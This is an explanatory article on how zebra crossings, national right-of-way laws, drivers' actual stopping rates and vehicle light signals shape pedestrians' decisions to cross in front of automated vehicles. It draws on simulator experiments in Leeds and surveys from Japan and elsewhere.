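# How crosswalks and other right-of-way cues affect pedestrians' decisions to cross in front of automated vehicles

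## What pedestrians have to judge when an automated vehicle approaches

An automated vehicle (AV) drives itself without a human watching the road. Pedestrians who want to cross in front of one can get evidence from both the road and the vehicle. Right-of-way cues on the road, such as stripes, signs and traffic lights, bear on priority, which is the entitlement to go first where two road users' paths meet. Pedestrians can also observe the vehicle's speed, its braking and sometimes a light or display that its makers have added. For about a decade, researchers have studied how people combine the two kinds of evidence, partly because an AV has no driver whose face a pedestrian could check.

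This definition excludes cars with a person at the controls, even if software does the driving. Uber and Wayve launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London in September 2026, but drivers remained on board (Lewis, 2026, *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London*). In many experiments, the "AV" is a computer image or an ordinary car with a hidden driver.

### One car, two kerbs

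A woman waits at a zebra crossing, a striped crossing without traffic lights, on a British street. A driverless car is 33 metres away and travelling at 30 km/h, so it will reach her in about four seconds if it doesn't change speed. If she were waiting where there was no crossing, with the car at the same speed and distance, she would have the same amount of time. Her decision would still be different, because she has to judge three things, and the crossing affects some of them more than others.

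Right-of-way rules determine who should go first. British drivers should give way to a pedestrian waiting at a zebra crossing and must give way once she has moved onto it, according to the government's guidance in *Pedestrian, cycle and equestrian crossings*. She has no such priority at a kerb without a crossing. Whom people expect to go first depends on custom, which can differ greatly from the rules. The pedestrian also has to predict whether this particular car will let her go first in the next few seconds. The crossing's markings can inform that prediction, but they don't guarantee that the car will stop.

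Differences between traffic rules and customary behavior can cause crashes. In their research survey, *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians*, Rasouli and Tsotsos (2018) retell the case of a driver who was extremely cautious at stop and yield signs. She had four accidents in four years, none of them legally her fault, and in three of them another vehicle hit her from behind. Rules and custom also differ, though less sharply, at British zebra crossings. Pedestrians should not start to cross until the traffic has stopped, but they commonly step out while vehicles are still moving, as Madigan, Lee and colleagues (2023) note in *Pedestrian interactions with automated vehicles*.

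Madigan and colleagues also interviewed 31 people who had just spent half an hour crossing a virtual street in front of AVs, sometimes with a zebra crossing and sometimes without. Twenty-three said the zebra had affected their decisions, and nine of them mentioned right of way. But two said the stripes made them more hesitant, because people in the UK do not always respect that right of way and they were less sure what the vehicle would do.

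With an AV, the three answers could differ in a new way. Rasouli and Tsotsos summarise an argument by Millard-Ball, who calls the encounter "crosswalk chicken". Stepping out in front of a human driver is very risky because the driver may be distracted or may not yield, but a pedestrian who is certain that an AV will stop takes almost no risk. By that reasoning, the woman at the plain kerb can cross even though neither the law nor custom is on her side. In 2018 there was little evidence on whether real pedestrians trust AVs that much. Rasouli and Tsotsos found that studies of AVs had concentrated on communication, displays, attention and perceived risk, and had "rarely addressed" road structure and social norms.

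### Places to cross

A marked crossing, which Americans call a marked crosswalk, is any place where paint or signs show that pedestrians cross. The term covers both zebra crossings and crossings with traffic lights, although the two work quite differently.

| Place | What is there | Who should go first |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra crossing | Stripes, no traffic lights | The pedestrian; drivers have to give way |
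| Signalised crossing | Traffic lights, usually with a red and a green figure for pedestrians | Whoever has the green light |
| Unmarked crosswalk | In US law, the unpainted continuation of the sidewalk across a road at an intersection | Often the pedestrian, though no paint shows it |
| Unmarked road | No crossing of any kind where the pedestrian stands | Usually the vehicle |
| Shared space | A street or area, such as a car park, whose layout and markings give nobody clear priority | Nobody clearly; people work it out |

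*Road vehicles* (2025), ISO's guidance on how AVs should communicate visually with people outside, sorts these conflicts by how much help road users get. Traffic lights are "supervised control". A zebra crossing is only "partially supervised" because the priority is fixed but nothing makes the vehicle stop. The next level covers places where only the law sets priority, and the last covers places where nothing does. ISO considers full supervision preferable but acknowledges that it can't be installed everywhere. At a zebra crossing, the driver may not know whether the pedestrian will cross, and the pedestrian may not know whether the vehicle will stop. Sometimes the vehicle is too fast and too close to stop, so the pedestrian still has to judge whether it can.

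### Reading the vehicle

The basic quantity pedestrians have to judge is the time gap, the number of seconds until the approaching vehicle reaches their crossing point at its current speed. Researchers also call it time to arrival or time to collision. It is distance divided by speed, so a vehicle 33 metres away travelling at 8.3 metres per second (30 km/h) leaves a gap of four seconds. According to Rasouli and Tsotsos, pedestrians usually wait when the gap is below about three seconds and very likely cross when it is above about seven. A four-second gap falls within that range, so some people accept it and others refuse. One would therefore expect crosswalk markings to influence decisions most at gaps like this.

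People do not perceive a time gap directly, though, and they judge distance better than speed. A four-second gap puts a car about 33 metres away at 30 km/h and 56 metres away at 50 km/h, and the longer distance looks safer. Rasouli and Tsotsos report that, for the same time gap, pedestrians cross more often in front of the faster vehicle, and *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) lists the same pattern as a finding of some studies. This bias adds to the danger because a faster car also hits harder.

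Judging a time gap means assuming that the car will hold its speed, but a car that is giving way slows down. So pedestrians also need to infer a vehicle's next move from motion cues, namely its speed, distance, braking and position in the lane. ISO calls such cues implicit communication, meaning behaviour that other people can read as information although it also serves another purpose, such as getting somewhere. A driver who holds speed or accelerates towards a crossing shows fairly clearly that they will not yield, while one who stops well short of the line is offering priority.

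Explicit communication is any signal whose only purpose is to inform, such as a wave, a flash of the headlights or an external human-machine interface (eHMI). An eHMI is a light, text, icon or projection on a vehicle that shows people outside what the vehicle will do. Madigan and colleagues tested a band of cyan light around the windscreen that pulsed about once every two and a half seconds. In its guidance, ISO advises designers to keep such signals consistent with the vehicle's motion and to avoid giving pedestrians advice. Lee and Domeyer point out in *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, their review of the past decade's research, that the guidance takes no position on whether AVs need eHMIs.

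### What goes missing with the driver

When a vehicle has no driver, pedestrians get no nod, wave or returned glance. ISO worries that people who have looked for these signals all their lives will keep looking for them in an empty seat. A test by Lagström and Lundgren, described by Rasouli and Tsotsos, gives this some support. A hidden driver steered the car from a second wheel while the person in the usual driver's seat pretended to drive. Every pedestrian crossed when the car was stopping and the apparent driver made eye contact, but 20% did not cross when he was on the phone, and 60% did not when he was reading a newspaper or the seat was empty.

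That is a large effect, but seeing a man read a newspaper at the wheel of a moving car is alarming in itself. Some of the 60% probably reflects surprise, which would fade as AVs became common, rather than the loss of a signal that pedestrians need.

Observations of ordinary traffic suggest otherwise. For *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020) watched 701 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles at six sites without traffic lights in Leeds, Athens and Munich. No driver honked, and two flashed their headlights. About 4% of drivers and 6% of pedestrians made a hand gesture, while 89% of pedestrians looked towards the approaching vehicle. In follow-up interviews, about half of the pedestrians in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver.

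The evidence is weakest on eye contact. Lee and colleagues dropped their category for it after a pilot because roadside observers could not tell with certainty when it happened. In *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles*, Dey and Terken (2017) concluded from video of busy traffic that eye contact plays no major role and that explicit communication is "rare to non-existent". But video that shows a pedestrian looking at a car cannot show whether she is looking at the driver. Rasouli and Tsotsos call these findings questionable because Dey and Terken had no accurate way of tracking gaze, and they see stronger support in the wider literature for the view that eye contact matters.

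Lee and Domeyer report that a more recent American study, by Pipkorn and colleagues (2025), found two-way communication in 60% of encounters between drivers and pedestrians. This result is compatible with the European counts because Pipkorn and colleagues counted movement and gaze as cues alongside waving, so a driver who slowed and a pedestrian who looked up could qualify. People exchange a good deal of information on the road, but very little of it through deliberate signals. Zebra crossings and stop signs had the lowest rate of two-way exchange while the driver and pedestrian were moving, which suggests that a clear rule leaves less to negotiate.

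Deliberate signals seem to come late, if at all. According to *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025), pedestrians generally rely on implicit information first, then look for an explicit signal to confirm it or follow what others do. Lee and colleagues observed roads with a 50 km/h limit, and they expect more gestures where traffic is slower, where the parties are close together, or where each is waiting for the other. The absence of a driver therefore probably matters little in ordinary encounters but more in slow, close ones where it is unclear who should go first, so problems are more likely in a car park than at a zebra crossing.

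ISO also raises a possible problem with motion cues. AVs may brake and stop in their own standardised way, and a pattern of deceleration that pedestrians understand easily in one region could confuse those in another. Pedestrians would then have to relearn what the vehicle's movements mean.

### How researchers measure the decision

The crudest measure is the share of people who cross before the vehicle passes. In the experiment by Madigan and colleagues, this share was 77% when the AV yielded and 26% when it did not. The measure is easy to interpret, but it doesn't distinguish people who cross with time to spare from those who rush.

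The accepted gap is the time gap at which a pedestrian is willing to cross. This measure works well when vehicles keep a steady speed, but it is much less meaningful once a vehicle brakes, because the gap then changes from moment to moment.

Crossing initiation time is the number of seconds from a chosen event until the pedestrian starts to cross. Madigan and colleagues measured it from the beginning of each trial, and their participants could cross either before or after the car had passed. An average therefore combines people who crossed before the car with people who crossed after it. If the average falls by two seconds, everyone may have set off a little sooner, or a few more people may have crossed before the car. Readers need to know what share crossed before the car to tell which happened. Times from studies that measure from different events are not comparable.

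Intention-recognition tests measure whether people understand what a vehicle is about to do. In *Autonomous Vehicle Visual Signals for Pedestrians*, Chen, Cohen and colleagues (2020) showed 17 people various light patterns on a stationary car and had them press Stop or Go on a phone as quickly as they could. The button records their choice, from which researchers infer how they read the signal. Stated willingness to cross is even weaker evidence, because people only look at a picture or a video and say whether they would cross. This method is inexpensive and reaches large samples without asking participants to step into the road.

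### Where the measurements come from

Surveys with pictures or video are the least like crossing a real street. A virtual-reality headset lets participants look around and, in some set-ups, walk. It also lets researchers stage encounters that would be too dangerous with a real car. For example, Lau and colleagues (2024), whose study Lee and Domeyer summarise, showed people an AV that signalled on its display that it would yield and then did not.

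In a walk-in projection room, participants don't need a headset. The one that Madigan and colleagues used at Leeds is nine metres by four, with the street projected around the participant and trackers that adjust the view as they move. Participants can walk across a full-width virtual lane. The drawback is that the trials are repetitive. Each of the 38 participants faced 52 trials in about half an hour, whereas nobody meets 52 driverless cars in a row on an ordinary walk.

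In all of these studies, the car follows a script. Linked simulators instead let a human driver and a human pedestrian react to each other. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a paper on how pedestrians respond to automated trucks, describes a study of this kind in Leeds by Kalantari and colleagues (2023), which had 64 participants and measured whether the pedestrian crossed before the driver. The paper lists the locations as two marked and two unmarked "midblock crosswalks". In American law, unmarked crosswalks exist only at intersections, so the unmarked pair are better understood as stretches of unmarked road. Because the driver was human, the results apply only indirectly to AVs.

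Hidden-driver tests, which researchers call Wizard of Oz studies, take place on real streets. A person drives while disguised as a car seat or hidden from view, so the car looks empty, but many passers-by don't notice. Lee and Domeyer report that only 18.7% of the pedestrians and cyclists in a study by Harkin and colleagues (2025) correctly identified the vehicle as an AV. In another, by Berge and colleagues (2025), 30% of cyclists noticed that there was no driver, and 98% did once the experimenters prompted them. When a hidden-driver test finds that people treat an AV like any other car, the first thing to check is how many of them knew it was an AV.

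When researchers observe pedestrians on public roads, the behaviour is unscripted and the danger is real. However, they cannot control who turns up or how fast the cars approach, and they learn little about pedestrians' motives unless someone asks them afterwards. Many observations may also be unusable. Lee and colleagues discarded 288 of their 989 observations because the pedestrian and the vehicle had not interacted.

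## Who has priority by law, and how often drivers give way

Some countries' traffic codes require drivers to stop for a pedestrian who is still waiting on the kerb to cross, while others require it only once she is in the road. The codes also differ on places without a marked crosswalk. Pedestrians can have priority there at most American street corners, and in at least some cases in the UK, Germany, Japan and China, although many people assume that the vehicle always goes first.

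| | Marked crossing without lights | Intersection without paint | Stretch of road with no crossing | Shared space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Drivers should give way to a pedestrian who is waiting, and must once she has moved onto the crossing | Turning drivers should give way to anyone crossing or waiting to cross | Usually the vehicle goes first | No set priority; drivers should go slowly |
| US (California) | Drivers must yield to a pedestrian who is crossing | The same duty applies | The pedestrian must yield to any vehicle close enough to be an immediate hazard | No special priority; drivers owe due care |
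| Germany | Vehicles must let a pedestrian cross once she recognisably wants to | Turning drivers must take special care and wait if necessary | The pedestrian must watch for traffic | In signed traffic-calmed areas, drivers go at walking pace and wait if necessary; elsewhere, mutual consideration |
| Japan | Vehicles must stop for a pedestrian who is crossing or about to cross | Vehicles must not obstruct a pedestrian who is crossing | The pedestrian must not cross directly in front of a vehicle | No set priority; drivers keep a safe distance or slow down |
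| China | Drivers must slow down, and stop when pedestrians are crossing | Without traffic signals, drivers must give way to a pedestrian who is crossing | The same duty applies | In residential compounds, drivers go slowly and give way |

### When the duty begins

In Japan, the law protects the woman at the zebra crossing, with a car four seconds away, before she moves. Article 38 of the *Road Traffic Act* (Japanese Law Translation, 1960) requires drivers to stop for anyone who is crossing or "about to cross". They must also approach slowly enough to stop at the line, unless there is clearly nobody ahead who might use the crossing. Drivers therefore have to slow down if a parked van blocks their view of the kerb.

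In Germany, the duty to give way begins at about the same moment. Under section 26 of the road traffic regulations, published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, all vehicles except trams must let people cross who recognisably want to use the zebra crossing. Drivers must approach at moderate speed and wait if necessary. "Recognisably" is open to interpretation. Someone chatting beside the crossing may not want to cross, but someone standing at the kerb and watching the traffic presumably qualifies.

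Under Rule 195 of the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to road rules, drivers "should" give way to a pedestrian waiting at a zebra crossing and "MUST" give way to one already on it (*Pedestrian crossings (rules 191 to 199)*). "MUST" marks a legal requirement. Ignoring a "should" is not an offence in itself, although a court can take it into account.

In California and China, the duty starts later still. Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 21950* requires California drivers to yield to a pedestrian who is "crossing the roadway" within a crosswalk. Article 47 in China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Road Traffic Safety* (2015) requires drivers to slow down at every crosswalk, but to stop only when pedestrians are crossing it. On a plain reading, neither text requires a driver to stop for someone still on the kerb.

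She would then have to step out to gain her priority, and California limits that too. A pedestrian may not suddenly leave the kerb into the path of a vehicle so close that it is an immediate hazard. The section gives no distance, but as a rough estimate, a driver at 30 km/h who takes one second to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, stops in about 13 metres, which is a time gap of about 1.6 seconds. If the car were 33 metres away, the driver could react just as slowly and still stop by braking gently, at about 1.4 metres per second squared. She could step out at that distance without much risk of breaking the rule, and the driver would have to yield.

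American states also differ on what the driver has to do. Texas requires drivers to "stop and yield", whereas California only requires them to yield, so slowing enough for the pedestrian to pass is sufficient in California but not in Texas. A full stop is also easier for pedestrians to recognize than gradual slowing.

A vehicle that stops at a crossing can keep pedestrians from seeing another one approaching in the next lane, and some traffic rules address this. Japanese drivers who pass a vehicle standing at a crossing must stop before they pull in front of it, and they may not overtake other vehicles within 30 metres before a crossing. German drivers may not overtake at zebra crossings.

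### Corners without paint

California law requires drivers to yield to pedestrians in painted crosswalks and in "any unmarked crosswalk at an intersection." Shouse Law, a law firm, quotes the state's definition and gives the example of a man crossing at a quiet Los Angeles corner with no lines, where drivers must yield to him as they would at a painted crosswalk. The exception is a corner where the local authority has put up signs against crossing.

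Many Americans do not know about unmarked crosswalks. 511 CCTA's *Pedestrians*, a page from a Californian transport information service, cites the vehicle code and has to explain what one is. People who have never heard of them will wait when they are on foot and, when driving, will treat pedestrians crossing there as having no right to do so.

Britain moved in the same direction when it revised the Highway Code on 29 January 2022, according to *Changes to The Highway Code* (2022), from the government's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA). Previously, a pedestrian at a side road had priority over turning traffic only if she had already started to cross. Under the new Rule H2, drivers turning into or out of a road should also give way to people waiting to cross it. Pedestrians should still look out for turning traffic, especially from behind, under Rule 8 in *Rules for pedestrians (1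 to 35)*.

H2 is narrower than the Californian rule. It covers turning vehicles, so it does not apply to a driver going straight along a main road when someone is waiting to cross that road, whereas California's unmarked crosswalks run across the main road as well. The British rule is also advice rather than law. It was unclear to the public from the start exactly where it applied, and one reader of DVSA's announcement asked whether drivers leaving a busy, fast roundabout should stop on it for a pedestrian waiting at the exit.

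German drivers who are turning must take special care of pedestrians and wait if necessary. In built-up areas, lorries and other motor vehicles over 3.5 tonnes must turn right at walking pace when pedestrians may be crossing the road the vehicle is entering. A place can look like a crossing without giving pedestrians priority. According to the state of Saxony's guidance for planners, central islands can have a good safety record, but pedestrians who use them have priority over vehicles only if there is also a zebra crossing.

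In Japan, drivers must not obstruct anyone who is crossing at or right beside an intersection without a marked crossing, whether or not the vehicle is turning. Kanagawa Prefectural Police's *WATCHING OUT FOR PEDESTRIANS* repeats this rule in plain English for foreign drivers. The rule covers only people who are already crossing, whereas at a marked crossing drivers must also stop for someone who is about to cross.

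### Away from any crossing

Chinese law gives both drivers and pedestrians duties on unmarked roads, even though people expect vehicles to have priority there. The Changzhou Municipal Government, answering a member of the public, explained that drivers should stop when a pedestrian is crossing a road that has no signals. The same national law requires pedestrians to make sure that it is safe before crossing where there is no crossing facility. These duties don't settle who should go first when a driver and a pedestrian arrive together.

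In California, pedestrians outside a crosswalk must yield only to vehicles "so near as to constitute an immediate hazard", according to Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 21954*. If the nearest car is ten seconds away, they probably don't have to yield. In Germany, pedestrians must cross promptly and by the shortest route, with regard to traffic. Where heavy or fast traffic or poor visibility makes it necessary, they may cross only at intersections, traffic lights, zebra crossings or other crossing aids.

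A driver with priority still has to avoid hitting people. In California, drivers must take due care even when the pedestrian has a duty to yield. The first section of the German regulations, as reproduced in DRK-Landesverband Saarland's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2013), requires road users not to harm or endanger anyone, or hinder anyone more than is unavoidable. Britain's 2022 revision of the Highway Code introduced a hierarchy of road users, in which the people in charge of the most dangerous vehicles have the greatest responsibility for reducing danger. Pedestrians still have a responsibility for their own safety and other people's.

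This general duty makes Millard-Ball's "crosswalk chicken" possible. An AV must stop for a pedestrian if it can, even when she steps out where she has no priority. She can still be hit if she steps out too close to it, because a car travelling at 50 km/h cannot stop in ten metres.

Under German law, when a driver who has priority gives it up, others may rely on this only if they have reached an understanding with that driver. Between humans, a nod or a wave is enough. It is much less clear what would count as an understanding when an empty car slows down on an unmarked road. An eHMI might be enough, or perhaps a complete stop. The regulation does not cover this, and a cautious pedestrian could reasonably wait until the car has stopped.

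Several American legislatures have relaxed the policing of jaywalking, which means crossing where or when the rules forbid it. Since January 2023, police in California may stop a pedestrian for jaywalking only if a reasonably careful person would see an immediate danger of collision. New York City legalised jaywalking in 2024. Neither change gave pedestrians priority in the middle of a block. A pedestrian who crosses there in California must still yield to a close vehicle, but is now much less likely to get a ticket when no vehicle is close.

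It is not yet known whether the relaxed rules have made walking more dangerous. California's state code, in the copy published by LegalFina, requires an official report on pedestrian crashes and on whether the rules have affected safety. The effect on behaviour is hard to predict. The threat of a fine may have kept some people from crossing an empty road, but the fear of being hit was a stronger reason not to step in front of a moving car.

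Priority rules are least detailed for shared spaces. The main exception is Germany, where traffic-calmed areas have their own sign. Pedestrians there may use the full width of the street but must not hold up vehicles needlessly, and drivers must keep to walking pace and not endanger or obstruct pedestrians. In ordinary car parks, only general duties apply. In Japan, for instance, the Kanagawa police advise drivers to keep a safe distance from pedestrians or else slow down. Such rules cover how drivers should pass pedestrians, but the driver and pedestrian must work out between themselves who goes first.

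### When nobody is driving

Legislators wrote most of these rules with a human driver in mind. California and China place the crosswalk duty on "the driver", while the German and Japanese provisions on crossings apply to "vehicles", which includes driverless cars. The difference is smaller in practice because only a person or a company can bear a penalty. Germany addressed part of the problem in 2021 by amending its Road Traffic Act to require that autonomous vehicles be able to follow the rules for drivers on their own.

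Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible for how each type of vehicle that the government authorises drives. Before authorisation, the vehicle must pass a test of whether it can travel "safely and legally" without human control or monitoring. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. For "safely", ministers must draw up a statement of safety principles that aim for AVs to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads to be safer overall than without AVs. The government called for evidence on those principles in June 2025 and planned to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027.

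An AV that fails to give way to someone on a zebra commits an infraction, because the Highway Code says drivers "MUST" give way there. The Code says only that drivers "should" give way to someone waiting at the kerb, so the legality test probably doesn't catch an AV that drives past. The same goes for Rule H2 at side roads. Pedestrians will therefore get the full benefit of the 2022 revision from AVs only if the safety principles cover this advice. There is a decent argument that they should, because a careful and competent driver follows the Code's advice as well as the rules that carry a penalty. But an AV's infraction record would not show how often it gives way to waiting pedestrians.

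When driverless taxis began operating in California, a police officer who saw one fail to yield had no driver to ticket. Under a law passed in 2024, officers have been able since July 2026 to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Unlike an ordinary ticket, the notice has force mainly because the DMV can restrict or suspend the company's permit. That could matter more than a fine, because every car in a fleet runs much the same software, and one car's mistake at a crosswalk may point to a fault in all of them.

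The notices give a pedestrian on the kerb little direct help, though they help her later if regulators use them to make the cars more reliable. When deciding whether to cross, she has to rely on what she expects vehicles to do, which she has learned from human drivers.

### How often human drivers stop

Japanese law requires drivers to stop for a pedestrian who wants to cross, even before the pedestrian has left the kerb, but most don't. In 2020, the Japan Automobile Federation (JAF) surveyed just over 9,400 vehicles at two crosswalks without traffic lights in each of Japan's 47 prefectures. Only 23% stopped for someone who wanted to cross, according to SoraNews24's *Japanese survey finds only 23 percent of vehicles stop for pedestrians* (2020).

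The national average is more reliable than any single prefecture's result, which is based on about 100 vehicles at each of two crossings. The choice of crossings can change that result a great deal. For example, Japanese drivers yield more readily to people waiting on a central island than to people at the edge of the road, and less readily where traffic is fast and heavy.

The 2020 figure is also out of date. JAF has repeated the survey every year, and the national average had risen to 53% by 2024, which means nearly half of the drivers still broke the law. The basic duty to stop did not change in that time, so publicity and enforcement are more likely causes of the rise, though the survey was not designed to separate their effects.

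The evidence for China is a reporter's account, Yan's *South China Morning Post* article *Zebra crossings are so hazardous China police are taking action*. Yan writes that the rules were rarely enforced after the traffic safety law was introduced in 2003, and that drivers ignored zebra crossings so habitually that many pedestrians did not expect them to slow down, let alone stop. By the time of the article, police were campaigning for "zebra crossing courtesy". The article gives no stopping rate comparable to JAF's, and it predates any effect of the campaign.

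*GEODRIVE-BENCH* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) tests whether AI models that interpret road images can correctly answer questions about local traffic rules. Its 5,053 multiple-choice questions are based on driving footage from six countries. For each country, Ma and colleagues wrote down what usually happens at a crossing without lights and what a car there should do.

| Country | Local practice, as Ma and colleagues describe it | What the car should do |
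|---|---|---|
| UK | Strong pedestrian priority | Slow early and stop before the zebra |
| US | Pedestrian priority, with behaviour varying between cities | Yield if the pedestrian intends to cross; stop if she enters the crosswalk |
| China | Pedestrian priority, mixed compliance | Yield, and expect people to cross late |
| Japan | Strong pedestrian priority, high compliance | Slow down a lot and stop completely |
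| Singapore | Strict pedestrian priority, strict enforcement | Stop fully |
| India | Pedestrian priority, weak compliance | Yield by law; in practice, slow down and assert itself in mixed traffic |

These descriptions, which Ma and colleagues drew from Wikipedia and earlier studies, are less reliable than counts of how often drivers stop. The entry for Japan reports high compliance at crossings, but fewer than one driver in four stopped there in 2020 and about half did in 2024, though Japanese drivers may well be careful in other respects. The American entry also blurs a legal distinction, because California's law covers a pedestrian who is crossing but not one who only intends to.

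The comparison by Ma and colleagues is still useful for how it classifies crossings without lights. They chose 13 traffic situations in which countries differ in law, compliance or road infrastructure, and they classed these crossings as a difference in compliance. This fits the national codes reasonably well, because drivers in every country in the first table must give way to a pedestrian who is already on a marked crossing. The large differences between countries are in how often drivers do so.

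The entry for India suggests that people who program AVs may have to choose between matching local driving and obeying the law. An AV that slows but then goes first fits in with the traffic around it, but it takes the priority that the law gives to the pedestrian. Always yielding is lawful but will surprise people, including the driver behind, and Rasouli and Tsotsos's story of the over-cautious driver shows that it has drawbacks. Yielding still seems better at a crossing, because the alternative endangers the pedestrian, who has no car to protect her.

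Software doesn't reliably infer such rules from how a street looks. The best unmodified model that Ma and colleagues tested answered 61% of their questions correctly from the image alone and 77% when they also supplied the relevant rule. In a sample of its mistakes on Japanese scenes, 84% came from lacking or not applying the local rule rather than from misreading the image. These were small, openly available models, not the systems that run driverless taxis, and the questions covered far more than crossings. An AV company can also program in the rules of each country where it operates, and these results are a reason to check that it has done so.

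### How pedestrians learn to discount the paint

At a stopping rate of 23%, more than three cars on average drive past a waiting pedestrian before one stops. If each driver decides independently, the chance that the first five all drive past is 27%. At a stopping rate of 53%, that chance is about 2%. A person who crosses the road twice a day quickly gathers evidence of how often drivers stop, even if she never reads the traffic code.

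A simple model shows how fast a visitor's expectations could change. Suppose she arrives in Japan in 2020 believing that nine in ten drivers stop at a marked crossing, and gives that belief the same weight as having watched ten cars. She then sees 30 cars approach, and seven stop. Combined with her starting belief, that makes 16 stops in 40, so her estimate falls to 40%. After she has seen 100 cars in total, of which 23 stop, it is down to 29%. Real people do not count this carefully, and one frightening near miss probably affects them more than a dozen drivers who stop. But the direction of the change is clear enough, and it matches what Yan reported from China.

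How much a crosswalk should raise a pedestrian's expectation that a car will stop depends on how much more often drivers stop there than at a plain kerb. JAF surveyed only crosswalks, so its figure doesn't show that difference. If 23% of drivers stop at crosswalks and almost none stop elsewhere, a crosswalk is still the better place to wait. But she will want to see the car brake before she steps out, because the markings alone aren't a good enough reason to cross.

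Drivers' habits can also reinforce themselves. Drivers in Germany must stop for someone who recognisably wants to cross, and drivers in Japan for someone who is about to. A pedestrian who expects nobody to stop hangs back from the kerb or looks at her phone until the road is clear. Because she shows less sign of wanting to cross, drivers have less reason to stop and, under these rules, a better excuse for not stopping. When they don't stop, they confirm what she expected. Where drivers usually give way, people stand at the kerb and look up, so drivers see that they want to cross and have more reason to stop.

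Pedestrians bring the expectations they formed around human drivers to their encounters with AVs. Some British interviewees told Madigan and colleagues that a zebra crossing made them more hesitant because drivers do not always respect it. When an AV begins to slow, a pedestrian with that experience may wait until she is sure it will stop, while the AV waits for a sign that she is going to cross.

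## How much a marked crossing changes the decision to cross

How long a pedestrian waits for an AV depends partly on whether the crossing is marked. The size of this effect is hard to measure on real streets, because streets with zebra crossings usually differ from those without in other ways too, such as traffic speed and the number of pedestrians. In a simulator or a video, researchers can remove the stripes without changing the car. In three such experiments, a zebra crossing multiplied the odds that people would cross before the vehicle by between 2.4 and 3.9. Some of those people crossed in front of AVs that were not going to yield.

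### A crossroads in Leeds

Madigan and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments. Their 38 participants stood at the kerb of a virtual residential crossroads of two single-lane, one-way roads. The AV either came from the right, along the road they wanted to cross, or came from the oncoming road and turned across their path. It started at 25 mph (40 km/h) and always stopped at the junction's white line, eight or nine metres from the pedestrian.

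In trials where the AV yielded, it crept forward from the line for four seconds at 3 mph or less, then stopped again about four metres from the pedestrian. It waited there for three seconds, or until she had finished crossing if she had already started. In half of these trials, the cyan light band came on as the AV began to creep. In trials where the AV did not yield, it paused briefly at the line, then accelerated past her.

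Each participant did 24 trials with a yielding AV, 24 with a non-yielding one, and four in which the AV never entered their path. Half of the 52 trials had a zebra crossing, and these were grouped in one block, which some participants did first and others second. The AV yielded equally often with and without the crossing, so the crossing didn't help participants predict what the car would do. Any effect of the crossing had to come from expectations participants brought to the experiment.

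Madigan and colleagues give the braking rate as "-8.33 m/s2", which cannot be right. A car that goes from 25 mph to zero in three seconds slows at about 3.7 metres per second squared, which is firm, ordinary braking, whereas 8.33 would be an emergency stop. The figure is almost certainly in miles per hour per second, since 25 divided by 3 is 8.33. The error doesn't affect the results, but anyone who rebuilt the scenario from the printed number would get a car that brakes more than twice as hard, and hard braking is itself a cue to pedestrians.

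| | With zebra | Without zebra |
|---|---|---|
| Average crossing initiation time, yielding AV | 6.08 s | 8.93 s |
| Average crossing initiation time, non-yielding AV | 5.22 s | 6.75 s |
| Share of crossings that began while a non-yielding AV was slowing for the junction | 33% | 11.2% |

These averages include people who let the car pass first, so the difference of nearly three seconds with a yielding AV partly reflects how many people crossed in front of the AV. People at the zebra more often started while the AV was still braking or creeping, whereas people without a zebra more often waited until it had stopped for them or passed. Braking and creeping together took seven seconds, so the average start at the zebra came before the AV could have made its final stop.

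The results are more striking for the non-yielding AV, which slowed for the white line and would have done so with nobody there. Yet when there was a zebra crossing, about three times as many people started to cross while it was slowing. Perhaps the stripes changed how people interpreted the braking, since a car that slows ahead of a zebra is plausibly slowing for the person standing at it. Or perhaps they made people bolder whatever the car did. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the AV braked in every trial. Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024) deliberately created a similar ambiguity in *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for*, using an AV that braked either for the traffic ahead of it or for the pedestrian.

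These early starts were less dangerous than they sound. A car accelerating as gently as this one did from a standstill nine metres away needs about four and a half seconds to reach the pedestrian's path, and walking across a single lane takes less than three. People who left while the AV was still braking therefore had time to spare, so the 33% is not a count of near misses. In roughly one trial in 25, the participant had less time because they stepped out after the car had begun to pull away towards them. That figure is the difference between the 26% of trials in which participants crossed ahead of the non-yielding AV and the roughly 22% in which they started while it was braking.

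Participants did not noticeably learn to distrust the zebra crossing either. They met each kind of non-yielding approach six times with a zebra and six times without. Neither their start times nor the effect of the zebra changed significantly from the first encounter to the sixth. The imaginary visitor to Japan, who updates her estimate with every car, would have become more careful by then. But half an hour in a simulator is short, and 38 people may be too few to reveal a gradual change. Three participants did remark afterwards that the AV had not always stopped at the zebra when they felt it should have.

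### What people said about the stripes

When asked an open question about what had guided their decisions, 18 of the 31 interviewees named the car's speed, 13 its turn indicator and 12 the zebra crossing. When asked directly about the crossing, 12 talked about confidence or safety and nine about right of way. Two said it let them behave more boldly, and the two mentioned earlier felt more hesitant.

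A pedestrian's confidence and her belief that she has the right of way may be the same thought, since she can feel safe because the rule is on her side. But she can also believe that the driver should yield and still watch closely to see whether the driver does, whereas feeling safe gives her less reason to watch.

People can be wrong about what influenced them, but the participants' reports about the light band can be checked against their behavior. In a later questionnaire, 18 participants said the band had influenced their crossing and 19 said it had not. The first group started crossing earlier than the second when the band was on, but the two groups behaved alike when it was off. This suggests that the reports about the light were fairly accurate, which is some reason to believe what participants said about the zebra crossing.

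### The light band mattered only without a zebra

Averaged over all yielding trials, people started crossing 0.6 seconds earlier when the AV showed its light band, at 7.21 seconds instead of 7.81. The light band made no significant difference at the zebra, and all of the detectable gain came from trials without one, where more people set off while the AV was creeping. If the light band had almost no effect at the zebra, it must have brought crossings forward by about 1.2 seconds in the trials without one.

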